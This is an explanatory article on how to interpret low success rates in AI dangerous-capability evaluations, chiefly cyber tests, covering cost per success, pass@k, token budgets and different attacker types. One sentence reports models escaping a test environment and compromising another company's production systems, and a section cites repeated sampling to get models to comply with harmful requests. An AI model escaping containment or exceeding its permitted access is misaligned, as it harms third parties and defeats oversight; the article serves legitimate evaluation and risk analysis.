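# What low success rates in dangerous-capability tests mean for different attackers

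## What a success rate in a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a pathogen. Developers run these tests before they release a model. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also run them, as do specialist companies such as Irregular. The result is usually the percentage of attempts in which the model completed the task. Developers and officials use that figure to help decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

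How much danger a low success rate implies depends on who is attacking. A method that works one time in a hundred is close to useless to a person with a single try at one guarded target, but a criminal who can use it on ten thousand targets, and does not care which of them fall, can expect about a hundred successes. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. It adds that the same model can pose very different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state.

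### From a threat to a threshold

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision a test is meant to inform. Evaluators then describe a kind of attacker and how AI might help that attacker, narrow this to a scenario with particular targets and a time frame, and identify the abilities the scenario depends on. In the paper's running example, an official must decide whether to allow a system that could help software developers with no security training attack the power plants or waterworks that employ them. These developers can already program and know the site, so a test of coding or outside reconnaissance would be of little use to the official. The ability worth testing is moving from one machine to the next inside the network. One danger level the paper suggests is a high probability of doing this without standard security products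 detecting it.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. A risk threshold is a limit on expected or probable harm, so it accounts for both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Developers mostly use capability thresholds. The main reason, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that ability is easier to measure than risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes capability as a common proxy for risk. Gekker and colleagues add that experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. However, a capability threshold doesn't account for how many people will try to misuse the model or what they stand to gain, unless whoever set it built in those assumptions.

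Success rates are evidence that a model has reached a threshold, but someone still has to argue from the tasks to the general ability. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model meets its "Critical" cyber threshold. It describes that threshold, without giving a percentage, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems with no person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks against real, current software and hardware. Irregular still judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

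Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's prospects compared with working without it. Measuring it requires a comparison group, so neither a success rate nor a threshold is a measure of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, randomly assigned to use either the internet or the leading AI models. According to CSIS, the trial found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. In another study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people using the internet alone. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts writing a good plan or carrying it out.

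### Runs, attempts and rates

A run is one attempt by a model at a test task, ending in success or failure. The model issues commands and reads the results until it reaches the goal or hits a limit. That limit is often a token budget, which caps the number of tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) the model may read and write in one run. In cyber tests the goal is commonly a "flag", a piece of hidden text that the model can get only by breaking in. Submitting the flag completes the task, so scoring requires no judgment.

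Language models produce different output each time, so evaluators repeat the task. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, so 22 successes in 100 runs is a success rate of 22%.

An attempt, by contrast, is one try by a real attacker at a real target. Publications in the field often use "attempt" for a trial in a test as well, which makes it easy to apply a test's success rate to real attacks without noticing the difference. Real attempts are also hard to count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) counts each time an attacker tries an exploit against a particular web-facing application or device, and leaves out the many devices that the attacker only scanned. Counting those scans as attempts would make the success rate far lower, even though nothing about the attacker had changed. The paper also notes that little data exists on failed attempts.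 For most real attackers, the number of successes is known roughly, but the number of attempts is hardly known at all.

The same average success rate can also come from different patterns of success. Suppose a model scores 30% on ten tasks. It may solve three of them every time and never solve the other seven, so trying again doesn't help. Or it may solve each task in 30% of runs, in which case an attacker who keeps trying will eventually solve all ten. Some evaluators therefore also report how many tasks a model solved at least once. On ten long attack scenarios, Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, but the model succeeded at least once on nine of them.

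### One task, from set-up to percentage

"The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network that AISI built for testing models. It has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in.

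In July 2026 the two government institutes gave Kimi K3 ten runs at this task, each of up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI, was due for open-weight release, meaning that anyone would be able to download and run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the task in 1 of the 10 runs and reached step 17 on average. The best closed models, which people can use only through their developers, had success rates of 6 and 7 in 10.

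The institutes concluded from that single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it and gives it initial access. This is reasonable, because a model does not complete 32 dependent steps by luck alone. But the conclusion is about whether the model can do this at all, and the 10% success rate gives only a rough idea of how reliably it can.

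A success rate depends on the test's set-up as much as on the model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have returned 0% for every model and seemed to prove that none could do it. Other features of the test make success easier. The network has a deliberately planted route to the goal and no defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Ten runs are also too few to rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds in one attempt in twenty on average would fail all ten about 60% of the time.

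### What the percentage leaves out

The first thing a success rate leaves out is price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro is also the weakest of these models at the task, but a weak model at a seventieth of the price can be better value. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed, alongside the success rate.

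The rate also doesn't measure how many attempts the attacker can make or how many different targets would do. Irregular points out that a failed attack over a network can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open. The attacker may then try again. A failed attack can also alert the defenders, who then close the way in for good. The consequences of failure may matter more than the price of the computing.

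A technical success also has no fixed value. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a hypothetical ransomware group that locks victims' data and demands payment. The group needs about twelve payments a year to keep going. If 10% of its attacks succeed technically and 30% of those victims pay, it gets paid for 3% of its attacks and must make about 400 a year. On these assumptions, a 3% payment rate is enough to sustain the group.

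The last thing a success rate omits is whether an attacker could tell which attempts had worked. In the test, the flag confirms the model's success, but a real attacker needs another way to check. In computer attacks this is often simple, because the attacker can see whether the target machine obeys commands. Where feedback is slow or ambiguous, an attacker with one good result among a hundred may be unable to identify it. AISI found a related pattern in its own tests, which showed that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

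### Four attackers

Security planners often define attackers by their resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses one such category from RAND, a US research organisation. The attacker in this category is roughly a single person with broad security skills who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on an operation. At $85 per run, $10,000 would pay for about 117 runs. But how useful a success rate is to an attacker also depends on what the attacker wants and what would happen after a failure. Four cases cover most of the range.

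| Attacker | Targets that will do | Attempts available | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-net criminal | Thousands, any of them | As many as the money allows | Little beyond the price of the attempt |
| Small gang with one target | One | Several, until the target reacts or the money runs out | Time and money, and perhaps a better-guarded target |
| State operator who must stay unseen | One, or very few | Very few | Discovery, loss of the way in, political fallout |
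| Group seeking mass casualties | Few | One | The end of the plan, and probably arrest |

The criminal in the first row is a wide-net attacker, one who tries many targets and does not care which of them fall. The gang and the state operator are targeted attackers, who want a particular target. Irregular draws the sharpest contrast between the criminal, whose main barrier is cost, and the state operator, who needs a high probability of success within a handful of attempts. The gang is between the two because it can try repeatedly, like the criminal, but only against one victim, who may learn from each failure.

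Giving the fourth attacker a single attempt is a simplifying assumption. It fits a group that must gather materials, work in secret and then act in a way that reveals the group. A 1% success rate gives this group a 1% chance of success, whatever a run of the model costs. But a success could cause so much harm that a 1% chance is still far too high for everyone else.

### Why low rates still matter

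By December 2026 the best models pass many cyber tests every time, so those tests have no low success rate to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two of the three groups of narrower tasks in Irregular's evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. However, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

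Low rates have moved to tests such as FrontierCyber, where nobody has planted a weakness for the model to find, and to cheaper and openly available models. On FrontierCyber, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. Kimi K3's rate of 1 in 10 is an example from the second group. AISI found that leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but warned that this gap may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. Open models matter out of proportion to their scores because their developers cannot monitor private copies, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can often remove its trained refusals.

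Defended, live targets are a third place to expect low success rates, but the evidence here is thin. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on tasks that test evasion of detection, a skill attackers need on monitored networks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51%, so this skill hardly improved, while scores for the other skills approached 100%. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, argued in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* in July 2026 that the field was very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The breach shows that attacks on real companies can succeed, but it doesn't provide a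 success rate because there is no count of failed attempts.

Outside cyber, physical work keeps many success rates low, but a low rate can still be plenty for an expert laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates and see which ones work. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses, a little over 5%. A novice without the laboratory could have had the same designs and produced no viruses.

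A low rate may also rise quickly. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and never finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower". The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, completed the first network in 6 of 10 runs and the second in 3 of 10. The success rate on Cooling Tower had risen from zero to 30% without the release of a new model, and no published test had recorded a rate of 1% in between.

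## What one success is expected to cost

A wide-net attacker cares less about a 1% success rate than about the price of a hundred tries. Irregular proposes measuring that price as the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed.

### From cost per run to cost per success

The same figure follows from the success rate and the average cost of a run. Suppose every run succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier runs. The attacker has to pay for the first run. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the attacker is back at the beginning and can expect to need as many further runs as at the start. If N is the expected number of runs, then N = 1 + (1 − p)N, so N = 1/p. A model that succeeds in 2% of runs needs 50 runs on average. Multiplying by the cost of a run gives:

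*expected cost per success = cost per run ÷ success rate*

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) derives the same formula for language models in general, treating the model as a producer and a correct answer as its product.

Irregular gives two examples from its own cyber challenges. In the first, a leading model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 a run, so a success cost about $224. In the second, the model had to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 a run, so a success cost about $965. The second challenge has more than twice the success rate, but a success costs over four times as much, so an attacker trying to limit spending would rank the two wrongly by comparing success rates alone.

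Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if the expected cost of one success is manageable, even when the chance of success is small. This is reasonable only if the attacker loses nothing but money by failing.

Few developers publish these costs. Irregular found that system cards, the documents in which developers report test results and describe a model's abilities and risks, usually contain little or no cost analysis. It names two exceptions. The card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost of a trial and of a successful trial on one cyber test, CyberGym. An update to the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gives the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges. Irregular's summary of its GPT-6 Astra results puts success rates first.

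On the $965 challenge, failed runs account for more than 99% of the expected cost of a success. A successful run cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stopped as soon as it reached the goal. Failed runs usually continued to the step limit and cost about $42 each, and an attacker should expect about 23 of them for each success. The limit was 1,000 steps on this challenge and 100 on the other. Irregular gives this as part of the reason for the difference in cost between the two challenges, so the evaluator's choice of limit affected the result.

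### What bad luck adds

The $224 is an average, and an attacker may need far more. Someone who spends that amount on the first challenge gets about 59 runs and has a 36% chance that they all fail. The probability that n runs all fail is 0.983 to the power n, which first drops below 10% at 135 runs, so a 90% chance of success requires a budget of about $514.

| Chance of at least one success | Runs needed at 1.7% | Budget at $3.81 a run | Runs needed at 4.16% | Budget at $40.18 a run |
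|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | $156 | 17 | $683 |
| 90% | 135 | $514 | 55 | $2,210 |
| 99% | 269 | $1,025 | 109 | $4,380 |

When success rates are low, an attacker must be ready to spend about 2.3 times the expected cost for a 90% chance of at least one success, and about 4.6 times for a 99% chance. An attacker who succeeds early can stop and keep the rest of the budget.

How much this matters depends on how many successes the attacker wants. A criminal who wants several hundred can plan around the average, since good and bad luck largely cancel out. Someone who wants one success and has $300 can pay for 78 runs, which gives a 74% chance of getting it. The calculation also assumes every run has the same chance of success, which is often untrue when the targets differ.

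### How long a run should last

An attacker with a fixed amount of money can buy many short runs or a few long ones. Evaluators face the same choice when they set a token budget, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a joint study with Irregular, suggests that they have often set it too low. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model takes one step and sees the result. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a tool that condensed the history during the run, and Irregular did something similar.

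In AISI's tests, success rates kept rising as token budgets grew, and each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, and AISI concluded that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. The study covered only cyber tasks. Its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

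Each long run cost little. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Evaluators spend more in total because they repeat many tasks many times, which an attacker who needs only one of those tasks doesn't have to do.

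AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success on difficult challenges at different budgets. With very small budgets, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is very high. It falls as the budget grows and more runs reach the goal. Then it rises again, because the extra tokens increasingly go to runs where the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a hopeless approach.

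The cost per success rises partly because the success rate grows only logarithmically with the budget. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the cost of a failed run, so it lowers the cost per success only if the success rate more than doubles. If each doubling adds five percentage points, going from 5% to 10% leaves the cost per success roughly unchanged, but going from 10% to 15% raises it by about a third.

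For the same reason, the budget with the highest success rate may use more tokens per success. To illustrate how much budgets matter, AISI describes a model that succeeds in 5% of runs at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. With the small budget, one success takes about 40 million tokens on average. With the large budget, the failed runs alone use about 117 million tokens per success, because seven runs in ten use all 50 million and still fail. A wide-net attacker would therefore do better with the short runs, while a targeted attacker with only a few tries would choose the long runs for their higher success rate.

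An evaluator can find the cheapest stopping point by doing one set of long runs and recording how much each successful run had cost when it succeeded. The table below uses invented figures for 100 runs. For simplicity, a run that succeeds partway through a stretch counts as having used all of it.

| Stop each run at | Extra spending | Extra successes | Cost of each extra success | Overall cost per success |
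|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $500 | 4 | $125 | $125 |
| $10 | $480 | 5 | $96 | $109 |
| $20 | $910 | 4 | $228 | $145 |

Extending the 96 unfinished runs from $5 to $10 is worthwhile because the extra successes cost $96 each, compared with $125 for the earlier ones. It isn't worth extending the remaining 91 runs to $20, because the extra successes would cost $228 each and the attacker could get them for $109 each by starting new runs and stopping those at $10. In general, a run is worth continuing only while the extra successes cost less than successes from new runs would.

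AISI suggests that evaluators look for this lowest point so that they can estimate ability without overspending. But the lowest point is mainly a measure of price, and an evaluator who stopped there could miss tasks that the model solves only in very long runs, like the 8% in AISI's own results. Evaluators also can't identify the lowest point until they have gone past it. It therefore makes sense to set the limit well beyond the expected lowest point and work out the cheapest stopping point afterwards. Irregular suggests tying the limit to the budget of the attackers being considered, which would at least give a reason for the number chosen.

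Some tasks can only be completed in a run of a certain minimum length, however many shorter runs an attacker tries. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. The pattern holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasteful runs don't fully explain it. No model succeeded on The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so an attacker who paid for a thousand runs of 10 million tokens each would probably have failed every time.

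### Zero Energy

Once a model succeeds in every run of a test, its success rate can't show further improvement, but the cost of each success still can. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. The newer model therefore succeeds for about 40% of the price.

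Those figures are medians, not expected costs per success. When every run succeeds, the expected cost is the average cost of a run, which a few very long runs could push well above the median. The often-quoted $50 and 5 hours 18 minutes are from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

The $168 is close to the $224 from Irregular's cryptography challenge, where the success rate was 1.7%. The tasks are very different, but the two prices would be about equally affordable for a criminal. An attacker paying $168 can expect to succeed on the first try, while one paying $224 can expect to fail dozens of times first.

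The test's limits affect the cost as well as the success rate. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the $168 excludes whatever an outsider would have to spend to bypass them or obtain a version without them. The test network also had no security team. On a network with one, defenders would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack, and an attacker they caught might have had to pay for another try or give up.

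Because of the set-up error, the cost of getting into the network is missing too. The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that they in effect started with a foothold there. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through.

Other features, such as the models' lack of internet access, may have made the test harder than a real attack. AISI describes the results as a minimum for what the models can do. A real attacker might therefore pay more or less than $168.

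### What the test bill omits

A cost per success goes out of date faster than a success rate. Irregular warns that a challenge costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and recommends repeating tests regularly or publishing token counts with the dollar figures. With token counts, readers could recalculate the cost at new prices. A tenfold fall in price lowers the expected cost per success as much as a tenfold rise in the success rate. At 38 cents a run, the 1.7% challenge would cost about $22 per success, although the model would be no better at it.

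Cheap open-weight models also push prices down, and they are catching up with closed models. They now lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An attacker who can wait a few months may therefore get the same success rate for less money. Cheaper runs don't reduce the number of failures, though, so they help little if failures would expose the attacker.

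Test costs also leave out most of what a real operation needs. A fuller estimate would have three parts:

- **Costs of every attempt**, such as finding a target, running the model and checking what happened. The attacker pays these for failures too, so they have to be divided by the success rate.
- **Set-up costs**, such as building the software that runs the model. The attacker pays these once and can spread them over all the successes.
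- **Costs of every success**, such as turning access to a network into money. The attacker pays these only when an attack works.

Small costs per attempt matter most when the success rate is low. At 1.7%, every dollar per attempt that the test leaves out adds $59 to the cost of a success. If somebody paid $30 an hour spends five minutes looking after each run, that adds $2.50 to the cost of a run and $147 to the cost of a success, which rises from $224 to $371. Set-up costs are spread over all of an attacker's successes. Spending $5,000 on tools adds $500 to each success for an attacker who gets ten, and $5 for one who gets a thousand, so a wide-net attacker can afford much better tools than someone with a single target.

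Spending in a test includes the cost of the model and the cost of the tools it uses, so an evaluator who counts only tokens would miss the tool costs. *Beyond Success Rate*, from July 2026, separates the two and compares security agents at fixed levels of spending. It covers both attack challenges and defensive investigations.

Irregular and the security company Wiz measured part of the cost of finding a target. For Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, they built ten websites with flaws modelled on real cases and tested three leading models from 2025. Given one website at a time, the models solved nine of the ten challenges, at an expected cost per success of under $1 for six and between $1 and $10 for the other three. When the testers instead gave the models the whole domain that hosted the challenges and let them decide where to look, the models no longer solved all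 nine, and the challenges they did solve cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

A success still cost only $1 to $10, but the models were searching a domain that the testers had filled with vulnerable websites. On the open internet, they might mostly search targets that have no usable flaw. Irregular and Wiz say that scanning at scale needs a separate cost calculation, and that their figures exclude developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to supervise it.

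They also had an agent help look for the weakness behind a real security incident at one of Wiz's customers. It worked for about an hour, made around 500 tool calls and found nothing. A human investigator who started afresh found the weakness in about five minutes. A single case with a 2025 model is little evidence of how often agents fail outside the laboratory. But the agent had started from a few partial results and never looked much beyond them. Repeated runs from the same starting point might have failed in the same way, and dividing a cost by a success rate is misleading when failures share a cause.

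### Who can get the advertised price

The cost measured in a test is the evaluator's, who has experienced staff and a well-tuned harness (the software that lets a model issue commands and keeps it working). Irregular points out that a skilled attacker with better tools might pay less per success, while an attacker who can't reproduce the harness would pay more. It recommends allowing a margin for this, but doesn't suggest how large.

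Two RAND studies suggest that the gap between skilled and unskilled users has narrowed quickly. In the first, novices and more technical users worked on hacking challenges for up to eight hours with some of the best chatbots available in August 2025. AI made no statistically significant difference. Participants generally struggled, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The chatbot's price was hardly the obstacle for these people, since they couldn't turn its help into a working attack.

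In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs on a user's computer. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

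The title claims slightly more than the experiment showed, because the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting novices. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installing and running Claude Code may still put off some non-technical users. But the prompts were simple, so a novice who got that far could plausibly get similar results on these challenges. For such a person, the model's price would now be much closer to the full cost of solving a challenge. That may not be true of a real attack, because the challenges had no active defenders.

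Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. A failed attempt can then make the next one cheaper, and the standard formula would overestimate the cost because it treats every run as a fresh start.

### When no run succeeds

The formula is undefined when no run succeeds, because it divides by zero. *Cost-of-Pass* treats the cost as infinite in this case, which is correct if the model can't solve the problem, but a few failed runs don't prove that it can't.

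Irregular therefore recommends that evaluators who report an unsolved task also report how much they spent before giving up, including the cost of running the model and of helping it, for instance with tools or human assistance. A complex task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one that the evaluators abandoned after $2.

The amount spent on testing also gives a rough minimum for the cost of a success. If every run failed, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the expected cost per success is more than a third of the total spent. A set of failed runs that cost $10,000 in total suggests that a success would cost at least about $3,300, which is more than many small criminals can afford. If the runs cost only $2 in total, the minimum is about 67 cents, which any attacker could afford.

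This minimum applies only to runs of the same kind, so the report should also state the limit on each run. An evaluator could spend $10,000 on thousands of runs that were all too short to finish the task, and an attacker who allowed longer runs might succeed for much less. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Irregular and Wiz list one of their ten web challenges as failed, but don't give the cost of the unsuccessful runs.

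## Many attempts on one target, or one attempt on many

Suppose a criminal attacks a thousand companies once each, while a gang attacks one company a thousand times. If the average success rate is 1%, the criminal can expect about ten successes. The gang's prospects depend on the success rate against its one target, which may be far from the average.

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

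*1 − (1 − p)^k*

At a success rate of 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 attempts give 63%, and 300 give 95%.

Evaluators use a related score called pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual way to estimate it. The evaluator runs a task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates the probability that k runs picked at random from the n would include a success. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The evaluator then averages it over all tasks.

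Kimi K3, for example, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs. Its estimated pass@5 is 50%, because a random five of the ten runs would include the successful one half the time. Putting the measured 10% into the formula would give only 41%. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased, and its estimates are too low on average. Their own method can't estimate success over more attempts than were run, so ten runs can't provide a pass@100.

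The formula assumes that attempts are independent, the success rate stays constant and the target doesn't change. Evaluators can come close to these conditions in a test. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) reset each task to its starting state before every run and let no data pass between runs, since pass@k would otherwise be unreliable. A real attacker can't reset a company's network, so a failed attempt may lower or raise the next one's chance of success.

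### Two ways to average 10%

Suppose a model has an average success rate of 10% across ten tasks. If its rate is 10% on each task, it has a 65% chance of solving any given task at least once in ten runs. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, retrying doesn't help.

A wide-net attacker who makes one attempt on each of 1,000 similar targets can expect 100 successes whether every attempt has a 10% chance of success, or attempts always succeed on 100 easy targets and always fail on the other 900. This attacker needs to know only the average rate, but a targeted attacker needs the rate for one particular target. If every target has a 10% rate, ten attempts give the targeted attacker a 65% chance of success. If 100 targets are easy and the rest are impossible, the chance is 10%, because that is the chance that the target is an easy one, and attempts after the first don't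 improve it.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Let m be the average success rate and v the variance of the rates across targets. The chance that a first attempt fails and a second one on the same target succeeds is m − m² − v. Dividing this by the chance of a first failure, 1 − m, gives the chance that a retry succeeds:

*m − v ÷ (1 − m)*

When all the rates are equal, v is zero and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. In the all-or-nothing case, v is 0.09 and a retry has no chance of success. A retry is never more likely to succeed than a first attempt on a fresh target, so an attacker who doesn't care which targets fall gains nothing by retrying instead of moving on, provided a new target takes no more time or money to find and attack.

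Putting an average success rate into the k-attempt formula overstates what retries achieve whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of runs, an average of 36%. With that average, the formula gives a 99% chance of solving a problem within ten runs. Calculated separately, the chances for the three problems are about 100%, 84% and 5%, an average of 63%. Milletarì and Kundu therefore tell evaluators to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging, in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026).

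### What repeated runs achieve

The best-known early study, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), gave models up to 10,000 independent tries at mathematics and programming problems, always with the same prompt. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one try. However, if all the faults had been equally hard, the DeepSeek model would have passed 56% in only five tries. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 tries.

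Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why the gains come so slowly. They analysed the results of Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and of repeated attempts to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across all of them usually fell much more slowly, following a power law. Under a power law, each halving of the failure rate requires multiplying the number of tries by the same factor.

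The hardest tasks make the unsolved share fall slowly as tries increase. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average share of tasks still unsolved after k tries is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1 ÷ (k + 1). Nine tries leave 10% of tasks unsolved, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%. If every task instead had a 50% success rate, the same average, nine tries would leave only 0.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of tasks with success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). The even spread has b = 1. With b = 0.5, cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes a hundred times as many tries.

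Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every harmful request succeeded within the number of tries allowed, so no group of very hard cases slowed the average, which improved faster than a power law.

Three studies from 2026 show similar unevenness in agents, which work through a task in many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 software repair tasks, with ten runs per task for each set-up. Li and colleagues gave models 20 runs at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four runs at each of 250 tasks that required finding and repairing security flaws. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives if every task had the average rate.

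| Study | Model | Average success rate | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 5 | 29.6% | 58% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 5 | 52.9% | 88% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 5 | 76.2% | 99% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 4 | 72.8% | 98% |
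| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 4 | 73.6% | 97% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 20 | 71.0% | Over 99.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 93.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last two rows resemble the ten-task example. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had almost the same average on the office tasks, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 of them in all 20 runs and 147 in none, while Kimi K3 solved 68 in all 20 and 31 in none. If attack targets behaved like these tasks, an attacker who tried many targets once each would do about as well with either model, but one who could keep trying a single target would do much better with Kimi K3. However, results on office tasks are poor evidence of which model is better at attacks.

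The security repair tasks test defensive work, but they are closer to the subject, and the comparison is similar. A run cost $3.87 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Four runs of the DeepSeek model solved more tasks than one run of GPT-6 Astra and cost $0.16, about a twenty-fourth as much.

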